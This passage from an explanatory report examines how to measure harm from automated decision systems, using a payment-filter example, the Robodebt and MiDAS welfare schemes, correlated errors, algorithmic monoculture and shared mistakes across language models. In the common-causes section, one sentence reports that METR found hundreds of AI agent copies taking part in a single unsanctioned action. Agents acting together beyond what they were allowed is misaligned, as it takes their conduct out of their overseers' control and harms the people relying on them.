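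The choice of default can greatly change the measured harm. Beckers and colleagues take an example from Richens, Beard and Thompson, who proposed a rival definition of harm. Half of patients with a certain disease die without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive, but doctors prefer Treatment 1.

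| Share of patients harmed | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Default is no treatment (Richens and colleagues) | 0% | 10% |
| Default is a cure (Beckers and colleagues) | 16% | 20% |

Richens and colleagues count a patient's death as harm only if the patient would have survived untreated. This is true of half of the 20% of patients whom Treatment 2 kills, so they count 10% as harmed. Beckers and colleagues count the full 20%. They also count a death under Treatment 1 as harm if Treatment 2 would have saved the patient, which is true of 80% of the 20% who die, or 16% of all patients. Both methods find less harm in Treatment 1, which explains why doctors prefer it. But if the default is no treatment, as Richens and colleagues assume, a hospital that turned every patient away would harm nobody. Beckers and colleagues consider that result unacceptable.

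A companion paper, *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), suggests that many disputes about harm are disputes about the default. In its example, a hospital uses software that is better than doctors at finding brain tumors overall, but the software misses a tumor that surgeons could have removed, and the patient dies. The patient's family compares the death with what a human diagnosis would have achieved. The hospital replies that using the software is the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with other outcomes under that policy. A payment company could make the same argument about every legitimate payment it blocks, and its total harm would then be close to zero. The formula can't settle such a dispute, but analysts who have to write down a default must show which side they have taken.

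### Combining harm over probabilities and people

To allow for uncertainty, Beckers and colleagues start with expected harm, which they calculate in the same way as expected loss. Minimizing expected harm can lead to a different choice from maximizing expected benefit. Suppose a patient is stable on medication with a health of 0.5, where 0 is death and 1 is full health. An operation would cure her completely but has a 10% chance of killing her. Her expected health is 0.9 with the operation and 0.5 with medication. If she has become used to her condition, so that harm is measured from a default of 0.5, medication does no harm and the operation does an expected harm of 0.05 (a 10% chance of losing 0.5). Minimizing expected harm would keep her on medication, even though the operation gives her higher expected health.

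Beckers and colleagues find that expected harm still conflicts with how people actually choose. In their example, a car trip at the speed limit has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash, and driving at 80% of the limit halves it. Expected harm favors the slower speed, but most people drive at the limit even when they know the figures. A weighting function *w*, which adjusts each probability before the multiplication, can reproduce this behavior:

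weighted expected harm = Σ w(probability of the circumstances) × harm in those circumstances

If *w* rounds one in two million down to zero, the faster speed has the lower weighted harm. To match some other fears, *w* would have to raise a small probability instead. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, presumably because they overestimated the chance of another attack, and road deaths rose.

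Weighting also explains an apparent paradox from the philosopher Alastair Norcross. He argues that most people consider one premature death worse than any number of headaches. Yet they accept that five million people may each take a one-in-a-million risk of dying to drive out for headache pills, although about five of them will die. They would be horrified if a gas leak exposed a city of five million to the same risk. Beckers and colleagues reply that these views don't contradict each other, because people treat the familiar risk of driving as zero and exaggerate the unfamiliar risk of gas, so the weighted harms differ.

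This is a plausible description of human judgment, but it is a dangerous way to assess a high-volume system. If a fleet of driverless cars made a million trips a day, the slower speed would save one life every two days on average. A weighting that treated the risk per trip as zero would also put the fleet's total risk at zero, so multiplying by the number of trips would not correct the ordinary habit of ignoring tiny risks, as it should.

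Beckers and colleagues also argue against simply adding up the results for different people. Adding up everyone's well-being would support killing one healthy passer-by to provide organs for five dying patients. Adding up harms avoids this if the default is that everyone stays in their current state of health, because killing the passer-by then harms him and leaving him alone harms nobody. But even a sum of harms ignores who suffers them. If a policy harms 1,000 people out of 100,000, most of us would judge it differently depending on whether the 1,000 were chosen at random or all came from one poor minority.

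Their solution is to sum the individual harms and add a penalty, α, if any group's average harm exceeds the population average by more than a set margin, β. In the payment example, the 1,000 customers who suffer all the errors lose an average of $2 a day, compared with $0.002 for all customers. With a margin of $1, the company would have to add the penalty. If the penalty were large enough, the company would prefer any filter that treated these customers fairly, even one with a somewhat higher total loss.

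The penalty is the same size whether the group's losses are slightly over the margin or a hundred times the margin. If every available filter harms some group disproportionately, they all receive the penalty, and the company is again comparing plain sums. The company also has to list the protected groups in advance, and it might leave out customers who send money abroad.

### Robodebt and MiDAS

Two welfare systems that wrongly accused people show how much harm a monetary total can leave out. Robodebt, an Australian scheme used from 2015 to 2019, looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. It spread a person's annual income evenly over the year. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* explains that this assumed stable earnings, which many casual workers and students do not have.

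In an invented example, a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. For the other half she has no income and correctly receives A$500 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$300 a fortnight. Averaging her income over the year gives A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights, which would entitle her to only A$150. The system therefore calculates that she was overpaid A$350 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed and owes A$4,550, although she actually owes nothing.

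The Robodebt scheme raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or about A$4,000 each, according to *Accountability and justice*, a Senate committee report. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the official inquiry, the government stopped relying solely on averaged income in November 2019 and decided in 2020 to cancel every debt that depended on averaging. The commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", in a passage that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

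In Michigan, a computer system called MiDAS looked for fraud in unemployment claims. The state stopped letting it decide cases alone in August 2015, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The agency later reviewed every fraud finding from the previous 22 months that nobody had appealed. These are the results from the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

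| Who made the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| An investigator, after the computer had raised the case | 22,589 | 44% |

SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* reports that the state reversed 43,928 findings in all. An earlier review of 22,427 cases that the computer had decided alone found 93% of them wrong (Associated Press, 2017), so the error rate depends somewhat on which cases the reviewers had reached.

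The Michigan cases also show why harm must be measured against a default outcome. In most of the reversed cases, the person had received too much money but had not intended fraud. Such a person could expect to repay the excess anyway, so the harm was the accusation and the penalty. State law set fraud penalties as high as 400%, according to another Associated Press (2017) report. At that rate, an honest overpayment of $500 became a debt of $2,500, and the harm included the $2,000 penalty but not the original $500.

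The state set aside $20.8 million for refunds, about $470 for each reversed finding. WXYZ's *Michigan reverses 70 percent of fraud cases, to refund $21M* reports that people had also lost wages and tax refunds while the findings stood, and that the state had to drop criminal charges against 186 of them. The $470 figure is a poor estimate of the average harm because it leaves out these effects, and because returning the money a year or two later would not reverse an eviction or a lost job.

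In Australia, the inquiry found that Robodebt had caused at least three known suicides, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*. *Accountability and justice* also describes severe psychological harm and a loss of trust in public services, which might stop people from claiming benefits they are entitled to. The 2020 settlement included A$112 million in compensation for 400,000 people, or A$280 each, in addition to refunds. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to court approval, according to iTnews' *Gov offers another $475m compensation for Robodebt victims*. The amount rose because victims appealed using new evidence about officials' conduct, not because the scheme had made new errors. The commission thought individual compensation would be too complex to set up, according to SBS, and suggested higher welfare payments instead.

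### Whether violations of rights can go into the sum

Some critics object to putting a price on such harms. Suppose a fraud system recovers $50 million in genuine overpayments and falsely accuses 10,000 people. Under a cost-benefit calculation, the accusations are acceptable if they do less than $50 million of harm. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2022) argues that fundamental rights set moral boundaries that a state may cross only in narrowly defined circumstances. On this view, a numerical scale wrongly implies that officials may violate a right by some percentage, and human dignity may not be traded off against anything.

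Critics also raise practical objections. A metric that looks neutral may depend on a value judgment. Missing a disease is usually worse than giving a false alarm, while convicting an innocent person is usually worse than acquitting a guilty one, so a single measure of error cannot suit both medicine and criminal law. One system may threaten several rights at once, and anyone who combines them has to decide how much weight to give each. Assessors tend to neglect whatever they have not measured. Outsiders can rarely check the numbers because private companies hold most of the data.

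The usual reply is that people who refuse to quantify a harm still weigh it when they decide. A payment company that runs a filter with 100 wrong blocks a day has already decided that the fraud it prevents justifies them. If the company never writes down how it weighs them, nobody can challenge the weighting. Robodebt gives this reply some support. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies document the assumptions and data behind the projected savings of such schemes, so that the finance department can test them.

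Orwat and colleagues accept that governments may weigh many rights against other aims, provided the interference has a legal basis, is necessary and is proportionate. Courts and legislatures normally make that judgment. Part of Orwat and colleagues' complaint is that the draft EU AI Act left it to standards bodies and companies. *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept*, a research project on the Act, warns of "risk hacking", in which providers who measure their own risks choose methods that put their systems in a less regulated category.

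The reply is a convincing argument for counting, but it does not justify subtracting benefit from harm. A welfare agency can report the number of false accusations separately from the money it recovers, without converting one into the other. Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk already allows for more than one kind of damage. Beckers and colleagues also need not treat benefit as the opposite of harm, because they allow a range of acceptable outcomes, with harm below it and benefit above it. How many false accusations to tolerate is then a decision about acceptable risk, which the agency or a court has to defend openly.

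### Finding a pattern in individual reports

A customer who has one payment blocked has no way to tell whether she was unlucky or belongs to a group that the filter treats badly. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, propose a method for finding such groups from complaints. They compare a group's share of the reports with its share of the population. The two are related as follows:

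share of reports / share of population = relative risk × relative reporting rate

A group's relative risk is its rate of harm divided by the average rate. Its relative reporting rate is the number of reports it makes per harm, divided by the average number. Suppose a group appears in the reports 1.75 times as often as its size would predict. If no group's relative reporting rate is above 1.25, this group's relative risk is at least 1.75/1.25, or 1.4. Its members therefore suffer harm at least 40% more often than average, even though nobody knows how many harms went unreported.

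Reports arrive one at a time, and an analyst who checks the figures after each one will eventually see a pattern by chance. One of the tests that Dai and colleagues use avoids this by treating the reports as a series of bets. Suppose customers who send money abroad are 1% of all customers, and the company wants an alarm if they make more than 2% of complaints. An imaginary gambler starts with $1. In a simplified version with a fixed stake, his money is multiplied by 1.98 whenever a complaint comes from this group and by 0.98 whenever it does not. If the group's true share is 2%, these bets are fair:

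0.02 × 1.98 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 1

The gambler's chance of ever reaching $2,000 is then at most 1 in 2,000. A company that monitored 100 groups this way would have at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. If the group actually made 10% of complaints, the gambler would typically reach $2,000 after about 150 complaints, or about two weeks at ten complaints a day.

Dai and colleagues tried their tests on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. They monitored 29 groups defined by age and sex. With the alarm set at twice a group's expected share, three versions of the test identified men aged 18 to 29 after 34, 61 and 69 reports, which would have been between late February and late March 2021. Studies published later confirmed the risk to young men. The comparison slightly favors the tests, because the researchers already knew which side effect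 to look for. They could not test for differences by race, because the reports did not record it. A payment company would likewise miss a group if its complaint form did not record what the group's members had in common.

The method also works poorly when badly harmed groups are less likely to report harm. If a group is harmed at twice the average rate but its harmed members are half as likely as average to report it, its share of the reports looks normal. Some Robodebt victims could not respond to the government's letters because of disability, disadvantage or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. In Michigan, appeals resolved only 4,955 fraud cases, about 7% of the total, and most of the findings that nobody appealed were wrong. The test can still work if reporting is equally low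 in every group, but an analyst would need some evidence of that, perhaps from reviewing a random sample of cases in which nobody complained.

Evidence of a pattern helps only if it reaches someone with the power to act on it. Australian tribunals rejected income averaging in numerous individual cases, as Community Legal Centres Australia notes, but the scheme continued. The royal commission recommended that the welfare agency identify tribunal cases with significant legal implications and bring them to senior officials' attention. It also wanted the tribunal's successor to publish such decisions, so that people with false debts could learn that others had already won.

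## Errors that occur together

The payment filter makes an average of 100 routine errors a day. If those errors are independent, the daily count will be close to 100 nearly every day. If they are correlated, the average can still be 100, but the filter may make hundreds or thousands of errors on some days and almost none on others.

### The same average with worse days

A system that makes *n* decisions a day with an error rate of *p* is expected to make *np* errors a day, however strongly the errors are correlated. If each wrong decision counts as 1 and each right one as 0, the day's total is the number of errors, and the mean of a sum is the sum of the means whether or not the items are related.

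The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, does depend on correlation. Each decision contributes p(1 − p). Each decision also forms a pair with each of the n − 1 others, and every such pair adds ρp(1 − p), where ρ is the correlation between the two errors. The total is

variance = np(1 − p) + n(n − 1)ρp(1 − p) = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, which measures how far a typical day is from the mean. For the filter's million decisions a day:

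Independent errors: √99.99 ≈ 10

ρ = 1/10,000: √(99.99 × 101) ≈ 100

Even a correlation of 1 in 10,000 has a large effect on the total, because a million payments form about 500 billion pairs. At that correlation, when the filter wrongly blocks one payment, the chance that it also wrongly blocks any other given payment that day rises from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000.

Correlation between errors also removes the main statistical advantage of high volume, which is that the total number of errors becomes more predictable relative to its mean. Even if the correlation between any two decisions is only 0.0001, the standard deviation of that total soon grows as fast as the mean as volume increases.

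| Decisions a day | Expected errors | Standard deviation if independent | Standard deviation if ρ is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 1 million | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 |

One day's count of errors is enough to estimate the routine error rate to within about 20% only if the errors are independent. If their correlation is 1 in 10,000, a million payments provide as much information about the rate as 9,900 independent ones. The company would then need about 100 days of records for the same precision, assuming that one day's errors do not affect the next day's.

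Error patterns can differ greatly even when they have the same mean and standard deviation. All three patterns in this table have a mean of 100 errors a day and a standard deviation of about 100.

| Errors on an ordinary day | Errors on a bad day | How often bad days occur |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | Every second day |
| 90 | 1,090 | 1 day in 100 |
| 99 | 10,099 | 1 day in 10,000, or once in 27 years |

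A company with enough staff to handle 300 complaints a day could cope with the first pattern indefinitely. Under the second, complaints would overwhelm it three or four times a year. Under the third, it would have a 96% chance of getting through a whole year without a bad day. If it did, the standard deviation in its records would be about 10, and its analysts would reasonably conclude that the errors were independent. A risk curve would distinguish the three patterns, but the company could not draw the curve for the third from a year of its own data.

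### Common causes within one system

Correlated errors usually have a common cause, a single fault that makes many decisions fail together. Every payment passes through the same code in the filter, so a mistake in converting currencies affects every foreign payment. If a bank changes the format of its address records, all of its customers may suddenly look suspicious. A wrong rule also causes many errors at once, as when Robodebt averaged the annual income of hundreds of thousands of people. Running the filter on ten servers protects the company if one machine breaks, but it doesn't protect against these faults, because all ten servers run the same software.

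The weekly update is the most dangerous common cause in the example. One update in 100 is faulty, and a faulty version wrongly blocks 30% of payments. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that each faulty version runs for exactly one day. Then one day in 700 has about 300,000 errors:

300,000 errors ÷ 700 days ≈ 429 extra errors a day on average

The average rises from 100 errors a day to 529, but almost no day has close to 529 errors, because 81% of all errors happen on one day in 700. The standard deviation is about 11,300. The correlation between two decisions on the same day is 0.24, which is 2,400 times the value in the earlier calculation.

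Copies of an AI model that work as separate agents can also act together. In August 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported that hundreds of agents had taken part in a single unsanctioned action.

Reliability engineers have long dealt with common causes in backup equipment, and their simplest tool is the beta-factor method. It divides each component's failures into an independent part and a shared part. The beta factor, β, is the fraction that is shared. If each of two components fails with probability *q*, the probability that both fail is

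P(both fail) = [(1 − β)q]² + βq

The first term is the chance of two separate failures at once. The second is the chance of a shared failure, which disables both components.

Suppose the payment company buys a second filter and blocks a payment only if both filters classify it as fraud. Each filter wrongly blocks 1 legitimate payment in 10,000. If 10% of those errors have a shared cause, the calculation is

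(0.9 × 1/10,000)² + 0.1 × 1/10,000 ≈ 0.000010008

or about ten wrong blocks a day. The next table gives the results for other values of β and for a third filter.

| Share of errors with a common cause (β) | Wrong blocks a day, two filters | Wrong blocks a day, three filters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 10.01 | 10.00 |

An engineer who assumed that the filters' errors were independent would expect one wrong block every 100 days. If β were 10%, the actual rate would be 1,000 times higher. The second filter is still useful because it reduces wrong blocks from 100 a day to ten, but it also lets more fraud through, since a thief now succeeds if either filter misses the payment. A third filter would add almost no benefit, and the company would do far better to reduce β, for instance by choosing a supplier that uses different data.

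β is hard to estimate because joint failures are rare. Engineers often have to judge it from experience with similar equipment or from how much the components have in common. The simple method also assumes that a shared cause disables every component, when in practice it might disable two filters out of three. More complex versions use a separate factor for each case, but they need even more data.

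### Many organizations with the same algorithm

Errors at different companies can have a common cause if the companies rely on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that this reliance, called algorithmic monoculture, can lead to worse outcomes even in normal times, and even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than what it replaces. The more familiar worry is that a shared algorithm does better in normal times but worse in a crisis, just as a single disease can destroy the harvest of a region that grows only one crop.

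In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same list of candidates. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can use its own evaluators, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. Under fairly general conditions, however accurate the evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose, even though both would do better on average if neither used it.

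The following invented case uses the Mallows model, one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan consider. The three candidates are worth $200,000, $100,000 and nothing to a firm. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor, here 0.5 for the evaluators and 0.46 for the algorithm. The evaluators then put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. These are the average values of a firm's hire:

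| | Other firm uses its own evaluators | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluators | $124,100 | $122,900 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | $127,700 | $123,600 |

Each firm gains by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, each ends up with $123,600, $500 less than if both had kept their own evaluators. If the first firm mistakenly passes over the best candidate, a second firm with independent evaluators has another chance to find her, whereas one using the same ranking takes the algorithm's second choice.

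The loss is small and occurs only within a narrow range of accuracy. If the algorithm put the best candidate first 61% of the time, both firms would do better with it than with their own evaluators. The theorem proves that a more accurate shared system can do harm, but not that such harm is likely. It also has little relevance to payments, because payment companies are not competing to pick the best few payments from a list. For them, the more serious question is what happens to a customer whom every company turns away.

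### People whom every system fails

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a measure of how often this happens:

homogenization = share of people whom every system fails / product of the systems' failure rates

The denominator is the share expected if errors were independent, so a value of 1 means the same overlap as chance would produce. In one of the paper's examples, two systems each misclassify two people out of four. If both misclassify the same two, the value is 0.5/(0.5 × 0.5), or 2. If they misclassify different people, the value is 0, even though each system's error rate is still 0.5.

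Bommasani and colleagues used this measure to test whether shared training data leads systems to fail the same people. Their data came from 1,000 German credit contracts, a US census survey of 3.6 million people and records of 21,790 law students. For the census data, they trained separate models to predict employment, income relative to the poverty line and health insurance. In some trials all the models learned from the same people, and in others each learned from a separate random group. Error rates were nearly identical in both cases, but models that shared data were generally more likely to all fail the same person, although in some settings the difference disappeared or reversed.

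The overlap in the census data was greater for individuals than for racial groups, whose values were close to 1. An audit that compared only racial groups would therefore have found little wrong.

Bommasani and colleagues found mixed results for shared models. They expected systems built on the same foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many tasks, to fail the same people more often. But when the tasks were to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, the failures of models trained from scratch overlapped more than those of models adapted from a shared one. The researchers suspect that the models trained from scratch had learned quirks of that photo collection. For text, a method that left 99.92% of the shared model's parameters unchanged produced about as much overlap as one that adjusted all of them. So the amount of software two systems share is a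 poor guide to how often they fail together.

In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Toups, Bommasani and colleagues applied the same idea to commercial products. They used a three-year record of how services from companies including Google, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM performed on 11 datasets, with three competing services for each. The table shows five of the datasets, and its fourth column is the product of the three services' error rates.

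| Dataset | Task | Error rates of the three services | All three wrong if independent | All three actually wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Sentiment of text | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| DIGIT | Spoken commands | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| AFNET | Emotion in faces | 27.7%, 31.7%, 35.9% | 3.2% | 17.8% |
| WAIMAI | Sentiment of text | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% |
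| FLUENT | Spoken commands | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 0.004% | 1% |

Homogenization, as Bommasani and colleagues measure it, is 3 for IMDB and about 260 for FLUENT. Much of that difference arises because accurate services have a tiny expected overlap in errors, so the ratio can rise much higher. The share of the most accurate service's errors that the other two also make is easier to compare, at 32% for IMDB and 53% for FLUENT. Toups and colleagues note that this share is often about half, in which case a user whom the best service fails has about an even chance that both competitors fail her too.

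Improvements to one service did little for these users. Amazon's service became more accurate on WAIMAI between 2020 and 2021. Both competitors had also failed on 36.7% of the cases it originally got wrong, but on only 11.6% of the cases it corrected. It fixed 78 cases that all three services had failed on and created 78 new ones, so the total did not change. Across all the improvements in the study, cases that both competitors had got wrong made up 27% of the errors that could have been corrected, but only about 10% of the corrections.

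Human experts also make the same mistakes as each other. Toups and colleagues compared two dermatologists with two AI models on 656 images of skin lesions, and the dermatologists' errors overlapped more than the models' did. But the models' overlap depended on skin color. For the darkest skin, the rate at which both models failed was 8.2 percentage points higher than it would be if their errors were independent, while for the lightest it was 1.5 points lower. The dermatologists' overlap did not vary significantly with skin color.

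Part of the overlap may come from cases that are hard for everyone. Toups and colleagues fitted a simple model in which errors are independent except that some cases are harder than others. The model matches the data only if about a quarter of cases are roughly 3.5 times as hard as average. They consider those values extreme, and all three services failed on some images that human labelers found easy. Shared training data is another plausible explanation, but they could not test it because the companies disclose too little about their products.

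The remedy depends on why all three services fail the same person, though the reason makes no difference to her. If a payment looks like fraud to any reasonable observer, a different supplier will not help, and the customer needs some other way to prove who she is. If the filters all learned from the same misleading records, a company could help her by using a filter trained on different records.

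### When the number of places is fixed

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that the danger of exclusion is exaggerated. Raghavan is also a co-author of the 2021 theorem. The paper's main argument is that a shared hiring algorithm changes who is left without a job but not how many. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether the employers share an algorithm or each use their own. Even when they share one, rejection by one employer does not mean rejection by all, because the first employer's second choice may be the next employer's first choice among those who remain.

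They also doubt that sharing an algorithm makes a whole social group more likely to be excluded. If every available algorithm ranked some group at the bottom, sharing one would be worse, because separate algorithms would exclude different groups. If none did, a shared algorithm could never exclude a whole group, while separate ones still might. They add that discrimination is easier to detect when all the outcomes come from one ranking.

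The arithmetic is right for jobs, but it does not apply to the payment filter, because nothing fixes the number of payments that companies approve. Suppose three companies each wrongly block 1 legitimate payment in 10,000, and a customer whose payment fails tries the next company. If their errors are independent, all three will block one legitimate payment in a trillion, or one every 2,700 years at a million payments a day. If they use the same filter, all three will block the same 100 customers a day. Hedden and Raghavan accept that fixed thresholds like these change the result, and they leave medicine and criminal justice for later work.

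Job interviews are an intermediate case, because each employer offers a fixed number but one applicant can have several. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated up to 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked people independently, 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model to rank real resumes, about 20% got none. Hedden and Raghavan would answer that an interview is worth little to someone who does not get the job. That reply is fair for employment but would not work for a welfare agency, where everyone who qualifies should receive the benefit.

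They extend their argument to lending, on the grounds that banks have roughly a fixed amount to lend. This is less convincing, since a bank that rejects a borrower can buy government bonds instead.

Hedden and Raghavan think that perhaps the strongest objection to a shared system is that it may stop learning. In their model, people repeatedly choose between two options and always take the one with the better record so far. If the better option does badly at first by chance, everyone abandons it and nobody discovers the mistake. When several groups keep separate records, each has its own chance of finding the better option. They prove that, over a long enough period, the better option is more likely to go undiscovered when everyone shares one record. A payment filter has the same problem, since a company learns much less about the payments it blocks than about those it allows. If another company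 accepts the same kind of payment, someone finds out that it was legitimate.

They propose a shared algorithm that combines many separate ones. They simulated firms hiring from a pool of 1,000 candidates, with random errors in each firm's estimates. Hires were best when the firms shared an average of all their estimates, slightly worse when each firm used its own, and clearly worse when they all used one ordinary estimate. The simulation assumed that the firms' errors were independent, so the benefit of combining real algorithms depends on how independent their errors are.

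### How often language models make the same mistake

Measurements suggest that language models' errors are far from independent. Kim and colleagues examined the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. For each pair of models, they looked only at the questions both had answered incorrectly.

| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing among wrong answers |
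|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when their companies and designs differed. Better models may therefore be no better at catching one another's errors. On HELM, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

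Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so models will choose the same wrong answer more often than random guessing would predict. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) correct for this by using the other models in their study to estimate how tempting each wrong answer is. On their scale, 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 is the maximum. They tested 38 models on ten sets of questions.

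Tieman and Markou also tried to predict which pairs of models would fail together by compressing the models' answers to 100 unrelated open-ended prompts. A compression program shortens text by finding repeated patterns, so two models that write in similar patterns produce texts that compress well together. They subtracted the similarity that came only from how often each character appeared. The pairs most similar by this measure had an average agreement of 0.167 on wrong answers, compared with 0.086 for the least similar. Comparing the meaning of the answers did not help predict shared errors, with an average agreement of 0.141 for the most similar pairs and 0.139 for the least.

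A company could use such a test to choose a second model, but it would probably gain little because the relationship is weak. The rank correlation was about −0.22 after adjusting for accuracy and meaning, and the relationship was statistically clear on only four of the ten sets. Even the least similar pairs of models agreed on wrong answers more often than they would by chance.

Correlated errors limit the value of asking several models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compares 15 models on legal questions. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right 99.6% of the time.

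Forecasts have the same problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data, but removing the suspect questions left the correlation at 0.78. The variance formula gives the benefit of averaging *k* forecasts with equally large errors:

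variance of the average / variance of one forecast = [1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k

For three models with a correlation of 0.77, the result is 0.85, so consulting two more models removes only 15% of the variance. Three independent forecasters would remove 67%, and three people with a correlation of 0.2 would remove 53%. GPT-4o dates from 2024. Newer models might differ, but the finding that more accurate models share more errors gives little reason to expect a lower correlation.

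These figures concern exam questions and forecasts, and a payment filter may use a quite different kind of model. But they show that a different brand name is weak evidence that two models make errors independently. The payment company would have to test this by running both filters on the same past payments and counting how often they make the same errors.

### Training models to fail on different people

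Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask whether developers can produce several accurate models that rarely all fail the same person. The most direct method is to train each model on separate data. If a model trained on a random sample has a 10% chance of misclassifying a particular customer, three models trained on independent samples have a 0.1% chance of all misclassifying her. But each sample must be large enough to train an accurate model, so three models need three times as much data as one.

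Developers with only one dataset can sometimes do nearly as well, depending on where the errors come from. Many learning methods involve random choices during training, such as the order of the examples. Running the method again on the same data may avoid an error that results from those choices, but every run is likely to repeat an error that results from an unrepresentative sample.

Cohen and colleagues prove that repeated training works for replicable methods, which usually produce the same model from different samples if the random choices are the same. The sample therefore has little influence on the model, and different random choices can lead to different errors. If a single run is reasonably likely to classify a person correctly, the chance that every model fails that person falls exponentially with the number of runs.

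They also prove that in some cases only more data will help. Suppose 1 legitimate customer in 10,000 belongs to an unusual group. A training sample of 10,000 customers has a 37% chance of including nobody from that group. If that happens, every model trained on the sample may reject the whole group. With 30,000 customers the chance is 5%, and with 70,000 it is about 0.1%.

The theory assumes that the training examples are correctly labeled and come from the same population that the models will serve. If an old filter marked legitimate transfers as fraud, three companies that all train on its records would learn the same mistake, however they divided the data. Competing companies also have little reason to coordinate their training to help customers they all reject. A single company could more easily coordinate the training of two filters, by using different records for the second and checking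 the overlap. If neither set of records includes customers of a bank that joined last week, the company would need to collect examples from that bank before either filter could learn to treat its customers correctly.

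## Harm that accumulates before a fault is stopped

A faulty update that wrongly blocks 30% of payments for a whole day makes 300,000 errors, which cost $6 million at $20 each. The total loss depends on how quickly the payment company withdraws the update. Leaving it running over a weekend would cost several hundred times as much as withdrawing it after five minutes.

### The exposure window

If a fault does damage at a steady rate, the harm is

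harm = decisions per hour × share wrong × harm per error × exposure window in hours

The filter handles 41,667 payments an hour, so each hour of the faulty update costs

41,667 × 0.30 × $20 ≈ $250,000

| Exposure window | Wrong blocks | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1,042 | $21,000 |
| 1 hour | 12,500 | $250,000 |
| 8 hours | 100,000 | $2 million |
| 60 hours (Friday evening to Monday morning) | 750,000 | $15 million |

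If the company screens twice as many payments, it has to stop faults in half the time to keep the loss the same. At 10,000 decisions a second, the same fault would cost $250,000 in about four seconds.

A slow fault can do as much damage as a fast one if it lasts long enough. An update that doubled the routine error rate would cost an extra $2,000 a day, and after 1,000 days the loss would equal that from eight hours of the 30% fault. Staff could well overlook it for that long, since Robodebt's wrong rule ran for about four years.

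When a fault occurs, staff have to notice that something is wrong, find the cause, decide what to do, stop the fault and repair the damage. Some of these steps can take much longer than others, as happened during an outage at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic between websites and their visitors.

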